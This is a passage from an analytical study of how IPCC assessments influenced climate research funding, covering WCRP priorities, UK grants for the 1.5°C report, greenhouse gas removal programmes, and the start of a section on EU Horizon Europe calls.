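The survey cannot show what climate scientists as a whole consider most urgent. It had at most 46 replies, and only about seven people separate first and second place in the table. Most respondents had already agreed to attend a meeting on the subject and probably cared more than others about its outcome. The wording of the options also affected the results. Asked to pick the worst gap in observations from a list of twelve, respondents put rainfall over land first, but three of the options concerned ocean temperature at different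 depths. When the analysts combined those three, the oceans moved into first place with ten votes.

The individual suggestions are more useful than the percentages. One well-informed person can point out that models omit small eruptions, and a funder can check the claim without knowing how many others share it. The WCRP also hoped to use the survey to support research directions it had already agreed, and noted that the IPCC connection could help scientists who were asking for better observations and equipment.

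### From a Grand Challenge to a grant

Since national funders pay for most of the salaries, computers and ships, the WCRP can only recommend research and try to persuade scientists in different countries to work on the same questions at the same time. The European Commission later took a more direct approach and convened its own panel of IPCC authors. One respondent in 2014 wanted long-term money for three large climate centres, in North America, Europe and Asia, but thought it unlikely and expected funding agencies to keep funding parts of the problem for short periods.

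By the time of the Bern meeting, the WCRP was focusing on six "Grand Challenges": clouds and circulation, sea level, extreme weather, water availability, the cryosphere, and regional climate information. Its criteria required each challenge to address a specific barrier to progress, with a good chance of significant progress in five to ten years. Each was also supposed to attract the best researchers "voluntarily". The challenge on clouds had four questions, including two that a research team could write a proposal around: what controls the position and strength of storm tracks, and what controls those of tropical rain belts.

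WCRP's *Scientific Steering Committee Workshop Guidance Document* (2014) assigned six of the Bern meeting's eight discussion groups to these six topics, led by the challenges' own coordinators. Every group had to say what gaps the IPCC had revealed and how to tackle them over the next five to eight years. The participants then found a good match between the challenges and the IPCC's gaps. This was likely, since many of the same specialists had worked on both, as they had with the American cloud programme. The sea-level group described its work as "entirely steered by the outcome of the last IPCC assessment", but it also reported that the discussion had confirmed what it was already planning.

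Participants found that the challenges gave too little attention to ocean heat and circulation, natural variation over years and decades, aerosols, and the carbon cycle. The two remaining discussion groups covered much of this, one dealing with aerosols and the chemistry of air, land and sea, and the other with climate over the coming decades. The WCRP later added Grand Challenges on carbon feedbacks and near-term climate prediction, which is the best evidence that the Bern workshop affected the programme's priorities.

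The request for near-term prediction can be traced furthest, because it goes back to the Sydney workshop, where participants wanted forecasts for the next ten to thirty years, the period for which many planners have to make decisions. Over that period, the choice of emissions scenario makes little difference to global temperature. Natural variation matters more, and much of it is in the oceans, so modellers start each forecast from the observed state of the ocean. Each model's own climate differs slightly from the real one, and the forecast drifts back towards it, so researchers have to estimate the drift and remove it. They test the method by "forecasting" past decades and comparing the results with what happened.

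In 2009, Doherty and colleagues put decadal climate forecasts second on their list of needs. Modelling centres ran the first coordinated set for the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), in which centres run the same experiments so that their results can be compared. The IPCC assessed these forecasts in 2013, but one group of speakers at Bern said nobody had yet convincingly shown that the forecasts had skill over land. The discussion group on the coming decades asked for agreed methods of starting the models and correcting their drift. It endorsed the Decadal Climate Prediction Project, which the WCRP's working groups had already set up for this purpose.

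That project became part of the next phase, CMIP6, and called for modelling centres to run at least ten forecasts from every year since 1960. The organisers of CMIP6 had published a proposed design in March 2014, six months before Bern, with the Grand Challenges as its scientific background, so Bern did not set the overall plan. Some of the scientists in Bern did not want another large round. Several survey respondents said that researchers had not yet made full use of the CMIP5 results, and one asked for "less model runs but more thought and coordination". Those planning new emissions scenarios replied that without the new scenarios, Working Groups II and III would lose their link to the latest climate models.

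The participants worried that the centres had too few staff and computers for all this. Among national grants, the most promising candidate for a link to the recommendation is Germany's funding for MiKlip, a programme to build a system for forecasting climate up to ten years ahead. Germany's research ministry began funding it in 2011, three years before the Bern workshop. MiKlip's coordinator, Jochem Marotzke of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, chaired the Bern group on the coming decades, so the experience of running the programme may have influenced the workshop's advice.

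The Sydney workshop was early enough to have influenced the ministry. But scientists at Britain's Met Office published a forecast of this kind in *Science* in August 2007, two months before the workshop, so German researchers could have got the idea without the IPCC or the workshop. The Sydney and Bern reports end with advice to the programmes' committees, and only the ministry's papers could show whether its staff used that advice.

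### Governments take note

Governments also hear about research needs through the UN climate convention. In Article 5 they commit to support, "as appropriate", international programmes for "defining, conducting, assessing and financing research". The convention's scientific advisory body, which is open to every member country, holds a regular research dialogue, usually during its mid-year session in Bonn. Research programmes and the IPCC present recent findings and describe gaps in knowledge, and delegates ask questions and comment. The advisory body then adopts conclusions by consensus.

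Doherty and colleagues mention an early meeting of this kind, on 5 June 2008. Representatives of the IPCC, the global research programmes and regional research networks for Asia and the Americas met the convention's member governments. They discussed the need to connect research on climate processes more directly with the options for adapting and for cutting emissions, and with the costs of those options. The Sydney recommendations both informed these discussions and drew on them.

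The conclusions of such meetings typically "take note" of the information or welcome it, and encourage further work. A government that takes note of a research need acknowledges that someone has reported it, but does not promise to fund the research. Many delegates come from environment or foreign ministries, while another ministry usually holds the research budget. The conclusions can still help an official argue for a new programme at home, since her government has agreed to the text.

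Even a firmer endorsement may not bring enough money. All the convention's member countries endorsed GCOS's 2004 plan for a global observing system, but in 2008 the organisers of the Sydney workshop wrote that investment in sustained observations had not kept pace with the demand for information. At their conference in Lima in December 2014, governments considered the IPCC's fifth report and invited research organisations to say what they were doing about the gaps it had identified, including those in Africa. Most of these organisations depended on the same governments for the money to carry out their plans.

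## The UK's 2016 call for research to feed the report on 1.5°C

In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC for a special report, due in 2018, on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions pathways that would keep warming to that level. Researchers had published little on either subject. In Britain, a research council and a ministry paid for studies to inform the report, so in this case the funding came before the assessment.

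### The missing evidence on half a degree

Governments already knew that there was little research on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming. Between 2013 and 2015, the countries in the UN climate convention had reviewed the 2°C goal with scientists in a series of meetings called the Structured Expert Dialogue. The request made in Paris built partly on that dialogue (IPCC, 2019). Livingston (2018), in *Climate Science for Policy*, analysed 34 hours of recordings of the sessions. Delegates kept asking the IPCC's representatives to compare the impacts of 1.5°C and 2°C, and the representatives kept replying that there was too little research to do so. Livingston found that many scientists in the IPCC then regarded 1.5°C as a distraction from the discussion of 2°C. They saw little reason to do the missing research until the Paris Agreement.

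One reason researchers knew little about 1.5°C was that earlier UN negotiations had concentrated on 2°C, as the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research network, explains in *The implications of global warming of 1.5°C and 2°C*. Dann Mitchell, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, similarly said in Physics World's *The IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5 °C* that researchers had done plenty of work on the impacts of higher temperatures, "but not this limit".

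The question was also hard to answer. Half a degree of global warming may matter a great deal, but in any one place its effect on weather, wildlife or the economy is small compared with ordinary year-to-year variation. The geographer Mike Hulme (2016), in *1.5C and climate research after the Paris Agreement*, thought this might leave the IPCC without a robust answer. He also thought that doing new studies, publishing them and having the IPCC assess them would probably take longer than the 30 months available. In his view, the IPCC could legitimately tell governments it was unable to write such a report, or at least not yet.

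Rogelj and Knutti also wanted to fill the gap, and in *Geosciences after Paris* they called for an accelerated effort from their field. In April 2016, the IPCC agreed to write the report.

### The call and its ten projects

In July 2016 the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), the UK's public funder of environmental science, invited proposals on "Understanding the pathways to and impacts of a 1.5C rise in global temperature". The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, then the ministry responsible for climate policy, shared the cost. According to *UK unveils research priorities for 1.5C climate change goal* (Pidcock, 2016), proposals had to either give the Committee on Climate Change, the government's independent advisers, evidence for the UK's carbon budgets or contribute directly to the IPCC's special report, and preferably do both.

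"Carbon budget" has two meanings. The UK's carbon budgets are legal caps on the country's emissions over five-year periods. The global carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The Committee needs some estimate of the global budget to recommend a national cap, so one project could serve both the Committee and the IPCC.

Ten projects shared £963,959. Six received the maximum of £100,000, and none received less than £75,000. The University of Exeter led three of the projects and received a third of the money. The total was about a sixth of what the government had agreed to pay the Hadley Centre for a single year in 1990, even before allowing for inflation.

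Five projects dealt with the global carbon budget. They studied how much carbon dioxide people could emit, how sensitive the climate is, how much carbon the oceans absorb, how much greenhouse gas wetlands and thawing permafrost release, and how much cutting methane would help. Two dealt with ways of reaching 1.5°C. One examined whether growing energy crops on a large scale to help remove carbon dioxide from the air would harm food and water supplies enough to outweigh the benefits. The other tried to make economic models show more realistically how fast people adopt new technology. The last three compared impacts on sea level, on plants and animals, and on the Greenland ice sheet. The Greenland project studied whether the ice sheet's collapse would become inevitable at some temperature.

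NERC and the ministry set the theme and the two tests but let applicants choose their own research questions. Pierre Friedlingstein of Exeter based his on a figure the IPCC had already published. Its latest assessment had indicated that total human emissions had to stay below 615 billion tonnes of carbon to limit warming to 1.5°C. People had already emitted about 555 billion, which left 60 billion, or about six years of emissions at the then-current rate.

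Friedlingstein thought that this could not be right. If 555 billion tonnes had produced about 1°C of warming, another 60 billion would hardly produce half a degree more. His proposal, in UKRI's *Quantifying the cumulative carbon emissions consistent with a 1.5C global warming*, identified three possible causes. Many of the models showed more warming to date than thermometers had measured. The estimate also rested on a single scenario, in which countries cleaned up air pollution, and so lost the cooling effect of aerosols, but did nothing about climate change. Finally, the models' feedbacks came from simulations in which carbon dioxide kept rising, and they might behave differently in a world that stabilised. (UKRI is the national research funding body that NERC later joined.)

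### Counting back from the cut-off date

Pidcock reported that a study had to be submitted to a journal by October 2017 to be eligible for the IPCC's report. This deadline mattered most to applicants because journals take months to review a paper.

| Time from the cut-off | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months before | December 2015 | Governments ask for the report |
| 18 months before | April 2016 | The IPCC agrees to write it |
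| 15 months before | July 2016 | NERC publishes the call |
| 11 months before | November 2016 | NERC announces the ten grants |
| Cut-off | October 2017 | Last month for submitting papers to journals |
| 7 months after | May 2018 | Last month for journals to accept them |
| 11 months after | September 2018 | Researchers brief British officials |
| 12 months after | October 2018 | The IPCC publishes the report |

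Half of the 22 months had passed by the time NERC announced the grants, even though it took only about four months from the call instead of the usual year or two. The grants started at once and lasted twelve months, so researchers had to submit their main papers slightly before their funding ended.

Applicants planned around the deadline. Friedlingstein named the special report as the main beneficiary of his research. He promised to publish in open-access journals that post papers for discussion before accepting them, so that IPCC authors could cite the work early. He also promised to send every paper to the report's co-chairs and to the lead authors of the relevant chapters. Before he had the grant, he wrote to two IPCC co-chairs, Valérie Masson-Delmotte and Jim Skea, to propose a one-day meeting in London in September 2017 where all the funded teams could present their results. Both supported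 the idea, and Skea offered to host the meeting.

### What reached the report

At least two of the ten projects produced papers that the IPCC report cites. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, which led one project and worked closely with two others, lists the main papers from all three. It says that the report cites the paper on wetlands and permafrost and the one on methane, but does not say this of the third, on land use. Friedlingstein's team told UKRI that the report had used its research, which, if so, would bring the total to three. For the ten projects together, the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (2018) says only that they and their publications "contributed". The number may well be higher than three. Even so, the ten projects can account for only a small part of the evidence in a report that cites more than 6,000 works.

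The wetlands and permafrost project shows how a team could get a useful result in a year. Climate models normally calculate temperature from emissions, but Garry Hayman and his colleagues ran theirs in reverse. They fixed a temperature path that levelled off at 1.5°C and calculated how much carbon people could emit while staying on it, with and without the carbon dioxide and methane that warmer wetlands and thawing permafrost would release. The extra gases cut the allowable emissions from fossil fuels by about 12 per cent, or just over three years of emissions at the 2017 rate. For 2°C the cut was 8.5 per cent, but this equalled 4.4 years of emissions because the total budget was larger.

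Friedlingstein's team used the measured warming to correct the models and estimated that about 250 billion tonnes of carbon remained, or some 23 years of emissions instead of six. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC estimated about 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contains roughly 160 billion tonnes of carbon. This was between the earlier 60 billion and the project's 250 billion, though the three estimates start from different dates and are not strictly comparable.

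Some of the people who did the research also helped write the report or advised the government. Rachel Warren of the University of East Anglia led the project on plants and animals and was an author of the IPCC report. Corinne Le Quéré led a separate Tyndall Centre programme on 1.5°C, which the same ministry funded and the Centre described as its contribution to the report. She also sat on the Committee on Climate Change, and meeting its need for evidence was one of the call's two tests.

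The UK government's *IPCC call for experts to produce the Special Report* invited British experts to put themselves forward as authors. The government also helped to pay for the research. On 11 September 2018, while governments were reviewing the final draft, all ten teams presented their findings at a London workshop for 45 researchers and officials. It was too late to add new papers to the report, but officials could use what they heard in the government's comments on the draft.

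This overlap is normal in the IPCC, whose review rounds give outsiders a chance to object. But other scientists usually have several years to repeat a study or find its mistakes before an IPCC report cites it. For this report, a journal could accept a paper in May 2018 and the IPCC could publish its assessment of it that October.

### Who sets the questions

Hulme published his article five months before the call, so he was warning about a general danger, not judging these grants. He accepted that governments may ask the IPCC for whatever report they like, since they own it. But he objected to the prospect of climate research being "corralled into servicing a tightly determined political agenda". He feared that work for the IPCC would crowd out research done out of curiosity about the Earth, to question the assumptions behind policy or to help cities plan. He also did not expect another round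 of studies to make much difference to politics.

The UK's traditional safeguard against this is the Haldane principle, under which researchers, not politicians, decide how to spend research money. Hulme thought it remained more or less intact. NERC's call put it under some strain, because the theme came from a treaty, a ministry paid part of the bill, and proposals unrelated to an official report had no chance. But the applicants chose their own questions, and the results did not all favour one side. Friedlingstein had worried in his proposal that the low estimate would make 1.5°C seem out of reach. His findings made the target look easier to meet, while Hayman's made it look harder.

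A second, undated British tender is better evidence for Hulme's concern. The UK government said the overall aim of the research was to support its diplomatic objective of "increasing global ambition for mitigation", and it expected the project to "identify the benefits and avoided impacts of stronger action". Stronger action almost certainly has benefits, but a contractor could see which result the government hoped for. NERC's call, as Pidcock reported its terms, was for evidence and did not presuppose the answer.

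In *Taking science by surprise*, Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) draw on documents and interviews with the report's authors to argue that the IPCC organises research as well as assessing it, and that 1.5°C acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation. Livingston's thesis, which includes an earlier version of this study, adds that well-established scientists and groups can lead and encourage the research that coming assessments will need. This is plausible, but many of the IPCC authors she approached for the thesis declined to talk, and those who agreed were mostly senior men with long experience of the IPCC. They were better placed to describe how established groups work than what newcomers found difficult.

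The projects had a year to produce results, so each group needed a working model and people who knew how to run it. Three of the ten projects used the same modelling system, and Chris Huntingford of the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology worked on all three. Phil Goodwin's team at Southampton already had a model that could run millions of simulations. NERC also expected the projects to build on AVOID2, an earlier British programme that had studied emissions scenarios and the impacts of 2°C, so they could move quickly in 2016 partly because of research funded before the Paris Agreement.

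The timetable also limited the questions that researchers could ask. None of the ten teams proposed a new programme of field measurements, according to Pidcock's published descriptions. This matters for permafrost, which modellers had left out largely because no one knew how much carbon it would release or how fast. Within a year, Hayman's team could put existing estimates into a model but could not collect better ones from the Arctic.

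The criticism that politics set the agenda overlooks that diplomats had also negotiated the 2°C limit that researchers were already studying. Developing countries and others at high risk had long asked for a limit of 1.5°C. In an interview by Bjermeland (2016), *We tend not to take into consideration the needs of developing countries*, Carl-Friedrich Schleussner of the research institute Climate Analytics argued that the history of the target showed how easily others neglected these countries. For them, the request made in Paris corrected a bias in existing research. The new agenda was still political, but more governments had helped to set it.

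Without new research, the IPCC would also have had much less to assess. For example, no one had made sea-level projections specifically for 1.5°C and 2°C, although some 600 million people live on low-lying coasts. The ten British projects were a small part of the research effort, and other scientists would have supplied many studies without them. An article in The Conversation claimed that researchers had never before produced so many independent studies at such short notice. The IPCC's deadline therefore probably redirected more research than NERC's call paid for.

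## Greenhouse gas removal: research on a technology the IPCC's scenarios already assumed

In April 2016, the month the IPCC agreed to write its report on 1.5°C, NERC held a workshop in London on greenhouse gas removal (taking carbon dioxide or other greenhouse gases out of the air). The IPCC's fifth report had made the subject suddenly important two years earlier. In most of its scenarios for keeping warming below 2°C, people remove carbon dioxide on an enormous scale later in the century, mainly with a technology that nobody had tried at anything near that size. This gap came more from the modellers' assumption that removal would work than from a finding marked "low confidence". Governments then needed to know whether removal would work.

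### Why the models chose BECCS

Most of the removal in the scenarios comes from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them for energy, and the operator captures the carbon dioxide from the exhaust and buries it. If new plants grow in place of the old ones, the air ends up with less carbon dioxide. A handful of scenarios also include new forests, according to comments by Ottmar Edenhofer, then co-chair of Working Group III, reproduced on Skeptical Science.

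The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, computer programs that combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. A modeller enters assumptions about population, economic growth and the price and availability of each technology, then sets a limit, usually on the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100. The program searches for the cheapest way to meet that limit. Many models do this by raising a price on carbon until emissions are low enough.

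BECCS does well in this calculation because the operator sells energy and also collects the carbon price on every tonne buried, and that price is highest late in the century. Economists also discount future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. For example, if avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 today and removing a tonne costs $300 in fifty years (both prices are invented), a discount rate of 5 per cent a year reduces the later $300 to about $26. The cheapest solution is then to emit the tonne now and remove it later. Because the limit applies to 2100, concentrations can exceed it before then, which modellers call overshoot.

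Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, worked out how much the fifth report's scenarios relied on removing carbon dioxide. For a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C, people could emit about 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015 onwards, or some 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. The models often used BECCS to remove up to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, which nearly doubled the allowance. Of the 116 scenarios in the lowest group, those consistent with 2°C, 101 required global net emissions to fall below zero at some point after 2050. A scenario can include BECCS without going that far, so at least 101 relied on some removal.

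Naomi Vaughan of the University of East Anglia pointed out that global emissions peaked by 2010 in all of the other 15 scenarios, whereas real emissions had kept rising. She said that anyone who accepted the models' other assumptions therefore needed BECCS.

The IPCC collected the 116 scenarios from modelling groups, many of which had taken part in the same comparison studies and used similar methods. If most groups minimise discounted cost and allow BECCS, most of their scenarios will contain BECCS. The figure of 101 out of 116 therefore shows how strongly the result followed from the method. It is not a probability or a vote, and it provides little evidence about whether anyone could build the plants.

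Modellers did test pathways without removal, and Fuss and colleagues reported that all of them were substantially more expensive. According to a passage from the IPCC's synthesis report quoted by Chatham House, a British policy institute, many models could not produce a likely way to stay below 2°C if bioenergy, carbon capture and the combination of the two were restricted. Chatham House also quotes the IPCC's warning that "no such plants have been built and tested at scale".

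### What the report told its readers

Clarke, Jiang and colleagues (2014) stated the assumption openly in *Assessing Transformation Pathways*, Working Group III's chapter on scenarios. They wrote that scenarios with more overshoot "often rest on the assumption that future decision makers" will deploy removal on a large scale. Their main cost estimates assumed that all countries start cutting emissions immediately, that they share a single carbon price, that markets work well and that the key technologies are available. Under these conditions, meeting the lowest target would reduce global consumption in 2100 by 3 to 11 per cent, with a median of 4.8 per cent. The scenarios behind that median generally included the use of BECCS.

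The approved summary also kept the caveats. The campaign site Geoengineering Monitor's *Intergovernmental climate report leaves hopes hanging on fantasy technology* (2014) quotes the passage in which the IPCC calls the availability and scale of removal uncertain and finds "only limited evidence" on the potential for large-scale BECCS. Although the site opposes the technology, the passage it quotes supports the IPCC's defence.

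Edenhofer was less guarded in person. In May 2014, soon after his Working Group finished its report, he publicly stressed the need for carbon removal, according to Bellona (2014), a Norwegian environmental group that favours carbon capture. He argued that the risks of BECCS were reversible while climate change could do irreversible harm. He was free to say so as an economist, but he also co-chaired a Working Group whose reports had to be neutral on policy, and few in his audience would have separated the two roles. Supporters could also quote the report itself. A Bellona (2015) briefing reproduced its statement that removal technologies such as BECCS were "fundamental to many scenarios" with low concentrations.

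In October 2014, about six months after Working Group III's report, Fuss and colleagues identified four uncertainties for research on BECCS: how much land, water and safe underground storage would be available, how the oceans and forests would respond to removal, what the untested technology would cost, and whether the public and institutions would accept it. The 2°C scenarios required BECCS to remove 2 to 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2050, and the upper figure was more than the 9.2 billion tonnes that the oceans were then absorbing each year. Fuss and colleagues wanted pilot projects and a large research programme spanning the natural and social sciences, but said they were not calling for large-scale BECCS.

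This was much closer to the scope of a funding call than the entries on clouds in earlier assessments were. But the article came from researchers, not the IPCC, and several of them worked with these models.

### Britain pays to test the assumption

NERC's notice *Greenhouse gas removal from the atmosphere* (2016) invited researchers, people from industry and policymakers to a workshop on 28 April 2016 to help define "a potential joint research programme". NERC held the workshop with five other research councils, the Met Office and the Department of Energy and Climate Change, then the ministry responsible for climate policy. The councils ranged from engineering to the arts and humanities, which suggests that the organisers already saw removal as more than a technical problem.

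A year later, in April 2017, NERC launched an £8.6 million programme, about nine times the total shared by the ten projects on 1.5°C. Evans (2017) reported in *UK launches 'world first' research programme into negative emissions* that the programme would support around 100 researchers at 40 universities and partner organisations. Four large consortia received about £1.6 million each over three to four years, and seven smaller projects received about £200,000 each.

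| Lead | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | Large | Technical potential compared with political and public support |
| Aberdeen | Large | Carbon storage in soils worldwide |
| East Anglia | Large | Whether BECCS and new forests are feasible |
| Oxford | Large | Mining waste that reacts with carbon dioxide |
| Lancaster | Small | Whether the prospect of removal weakens emission cuts |
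| Edinburgh | Small | Lasting damage from overshoot |
| Cranfield | Small | Fair ways to compare removal methods |
| Bristol | Small | How countries count removal by land |
| Reading | Small | Trees on working farms |
| Royal Holloway | Small | Taking methane out of the air |
| Cardiff | Small | Slag from iron and steel works |

Vaughan's consortium at East Anglia dealt most directly with the fifth report's scenarios. Its engineers were to follow the whole supply chain, from planting crops to burying the carbon dioxide, to check whether BECCS would remove as much as modellers assumed. Climate scientists at the Met Office would look for side effects of planting forests and energy crops on so much land, and social scientists would study whether it was politically plausible. A positive result was not guaranteed, because clearing forest for energy crops, for instance, can release enough carbon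 from trees and soil to cancel much of the benefit.

The Edinburgh project studied overshoot, a period when warming exceeds 2°C before temperatures fall. Simon Tett and Vivian Scott compared it to overcooking a cake and then cooling it in the fridge, because the cake is still overcooked even if the total heat comes out right. Some of the damage from overshoot might remain after temperatures fell, and a calculation based only on the greenhouse gas concentration in 2100 would miss it.

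Nils Markusson's project at Lancaster asked whether the prospect of removal would make governments and companies do less to cut emissions. A minister who expects cheap removal in 2060 may feel less pressure to close coal plants in 2020. If removal then fails, her successors will have no way to undo the extra emissions. Markusson also planned to study whether removal would instead support emission cuts, though he told Evans that this was the less worrying outcome. *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018), published in the project's second year, approached the question through politics and culture as well as economics.

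Evans asked the project leaders whether the world could meet its climate targets without removal, and most thought it highly unlikely. Their answers are weak evidence on that question, since they had all just won grants to study removal, but better evidence of where the subject came from. Vaughan cited the 101 scenarios out of 116, and Pete Smith, who led the Aberdeen consortium, said that most models could not reach 2°C without removal. Smith had co-written the 2014 article by Fuss and colleagues, and Vaughan had contributed to the IPCC chapter on scenarios. As with the American cloud programme, some of the people who described the gap later received money to study it.

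The IPCC's role is easier to trace here than it was with clouds, but the IPCC was not the only cause. The Paris Agreement set the goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and the workshop took place four months later. Steve Smith of the Committee on Climate Change explained the programme's value in terms of that goal. Britain also had legally binding carbon targets.

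Germany had also funded research on removal, through a €10 million programme launched in 2013, before Working Group III published its volume of the fifth report. The programme covered climate engineering in general, including proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and only some of its projects dealt with removal. Britain's claim to a world first therefore holds only for a national programme devoted to removal. The German programme shows that funders could take up the subject before the IPCC report was finished. The scenarios may still have influenced them, because modellers had been publishing and discussing low pathways with BECCS for several years by then.

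### From whether to how

In 2021 the British government followed this work with a larger, £31.5 million programme called the Greenhouse Gas Removal Demonstrators. UKRI, which by then included NERC, set aside £22.5 million for field demonstrations, £6.1 million for a hub to study economics, law, ethics and public opinion, and £1.5 million to help businesses. The aims had changed since 2017. UKRI wanted to "assess sustainable routes for large-scale removal", help the country reach net zero emissions and gain a share of a future world market it estimated at £400 billion. The programme assumed that Britain would need some method of removal, though applicants could still find that a particular method did not work.

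The five demonstrators tested biochar (charcoal made from plant material and mixed into soil), crushed rock spread on fields, new woodland, restored peat, and perennial crops for BECCS. Their trials ran on farms, uplands and peatlands across Britain. *The UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund Greenhouse Gas Removal Demonstrators (GGR-D) Programme* (Westbury, Arlinghaus and colleagues, December 2025) summarises the results.

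The same method could benefit the environment in one place and harm it in another, so a national average is a poor guide to what a farmer should do. Energy crops take up carbon faster than newly planted trees in the near term, while crushed rock works gradually. Early trials that combined methods on the same land, such as biochar on peat, gave promising results. Combining methods is useful because they otherwise compete for land and plant material.

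Farmers saw the methods differently from climate modellers. They were more interested in biochar for their soil than for carbon markets, and they generally thought of perennial crops as fuel or raw material. They had good reason, since Britain had no commercial-scale BECCS plants and no geological storage for the carbon. The programme's BECCS demonstrator studied how to grow the crops, where they would yield most and why farmers might plant them. It did not build a facility to burn them and bury the carbon dioxide, the part of the chain that the IPCC had called untested in 2014.

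Westbury and colleagues reported that Britain removes about 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it with forests. Projects in the pipeline that use novel methods would remove about 2.8 million tonnes a year, compared with a government target of 5 million by 2030 and 36 million in the official advisers' pathway for 2050. BECCS accounts for 2.7 million tonnes of that pipeline, so almost all of it depends on plants that do not yet operate commercially. They also found that the methods lacked agreed standards for measuring how much carbon they removed, and that regulations had not caught up with some of them.

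They nevertheless concluded that removal in Britain "can successfully contribute" to net zero, and called for more long-term trials and for policies to create demand. Most of them had run the projects or the hub, and officials from the departments and councils concerned had reviewed the text. These ties are a reason to give the recommendations less weight than the measurements, though they do not make the measurements wrong.

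Public funding for removal research had grown quickly by then. Westbury and colleagues put British research and development funding for removal at £145 million from 2021 to 2025, about seventeen times the size of the 2017 programme.

### Did a neutral report steer the research?

The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue in *The politics of anticipation* (2018) that the IPCC made this future look normal while claiming only to describe it. They start with how the IPCC obtained its scenarios. In 2006 the Panel stopped producing them itself and asked modellers to do so, partly to preserve its independence as an assessor. The modellers were to supply one small set of pathways for climate scientists everywhere to use, each ending in 2100 with a given amount of extra heat trapped by the atmosphere.

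At a meeting in September 2007, experts disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should lead to an extra 2.9 or 2.6 watts of trapped heat per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a pathway as low as 2.6, so it hardly represented the published research. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would be "policy prescriptive", because it would remove a possible future from scientific assessment and from politicians' view. The pathway's creators doubted that it was technically feasible.

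A special committee examined the modelling, and four modelling teams produced 2.6 pathways to test whether the result could be repeated. All four relied heavily on BECCS, and the committee warned that their assumptions about technology and institutions would be very hard to meet. It recommended the pathway anyway, because the logic was sound and others could reproduce the result. Beck and Mahony point out that the older IPCC scenarios were based on plausible stories about how societies might develop. By their account, a procedure designed to keep the Panel out of politics led to more speculative scenarios than before.

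Once the IPCC had used the pathway, negotiators could point to it as evidence that 2°C was still within reach. Beck and Mahony argue that it informed the Paris Agreement and made overshoot and removal acceptable subjects for policy, perhaps ahead of drastic cuts in emissions. They call this influence the IPCC's "world-making" power. They also object that overshoot moves the work from the present generation to later ones and favours countries with high emissions now, because those countries have to do less in the near term.

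Their evidence is strongest on politics, but they also show that, in research, the pathways favoured questions a cost model can handle and marginalised behaviour and social change. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) adds figures on this second point. It examined all 33,585 references in Working Group III's six reports and found that about 10 per cent came from researchers who work with integrated assessment models, three to eight times the field's share of published research on cutting emissions. In the fifth report, a single chapter that drew heavily on such research received 19 per cent of the citations in the summary for policymakers.

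Twenty-one researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling papers that the fifth report cited, and most of the field's leading contributors were also IPCC authors. That is a small group to define the world's options. The study measures how prominent the field is in the reports, but it cannot show how much money the reports brought the field. Gusheva and colleagues also suggest a less troubling reason for that prominence, that no other field had combined its results so systematically in a form policymakers could use.

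Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its scenarios were conditional and labelled as such, and Beck and Mahony largely accept this. They write that the modellers acknowledged their critical assumptions quite openly, but that the warnings tended to get lost as results passed from modellers to users. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of Working Group I for the sixth report, was more critical of the fifth. In remarks that Beck and Mahony quote, she said that its pathways had included removal "not in a fully transparent way". A caveat in the text is of limited use if people repeat the figure without it, though it is hard to see what the IPCC could have done about 101 out of 116 except print the assumption beside it.

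The Panel also had no neutral choice in 2007, because dropping the low pathway would have been at least as political as keeping it. It would have suggested that 2°C was out of reach. Governments, especially in the European Union, were already asking for a low pathway, so some of the influence ran from governments to the modellers.

The British case partly answers the criticism. The IPCC's scenarios drew money towards removal, but the 2017 programme used much of that money to test what the modellers had taken for granted, including whether removal would weaken emission cuts. Some of the resulting research did little to promote removal. *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a later study published by the British government, estimated that removal could take 20 to 40 per cent of all energy system costs from 2050 if the world overshot 1.5°C by a very wide margin, and described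 this as probably economically unsustainable. That is a serious problem for an option that the models had selected because it was cheap.

The answer is weaker for the 2021 programme. By then the question was mostly how to remove carbon, no longer whether to rely on removing it, which is roughly the shift Beck and Mahony had described. But the government also had its own reason to pursue removal. It had committed Britain to net zero by 2050, and since no one expects farming and aviation to stop emitting entirely, it would have needed some removal even if the IPCC had never published a scenario with BECCS.

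Germany's publicly funded climate engineering programme also funded criticism of the subject, including *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2017), which made the first version of the argument. The IPCC took up some of the criticism. For the report on 1.5°C, it planned to assess whether the technologies that the models favoured were feasible, and what governance, finance and changes in behaviour they would need. In the sixth report, integrated assessment modellers accounted for a smaller share of Working Group III's references, mainly because other fields had grown faster.

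## The European Commission's list of gaps from the sixth report, and the calls that cite it

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), provides the clearest written link between an IPCC report and a funding call. Its research department hired some of the scientists who wrote the sixth report to describe the gaps in climate science, published the result in 2024, and cited it the following year in a call worth €45 million. Readers can compare the texts of these documents, whereas for clouds and greenhouse gas removal, most of the evidence of the IPCC's influence consists of dates and shared names.

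### Twenty-seven experts and 52 gaps

The Commission funds research through Horizon Europe, a programme with a budget of nearly €100 billion for 2021 to 2027. It announces its calls in work programmes, which run to hundreds of pages and cover a year or two. Each work programme consists of topics, each with its own scope, budget and deadline.

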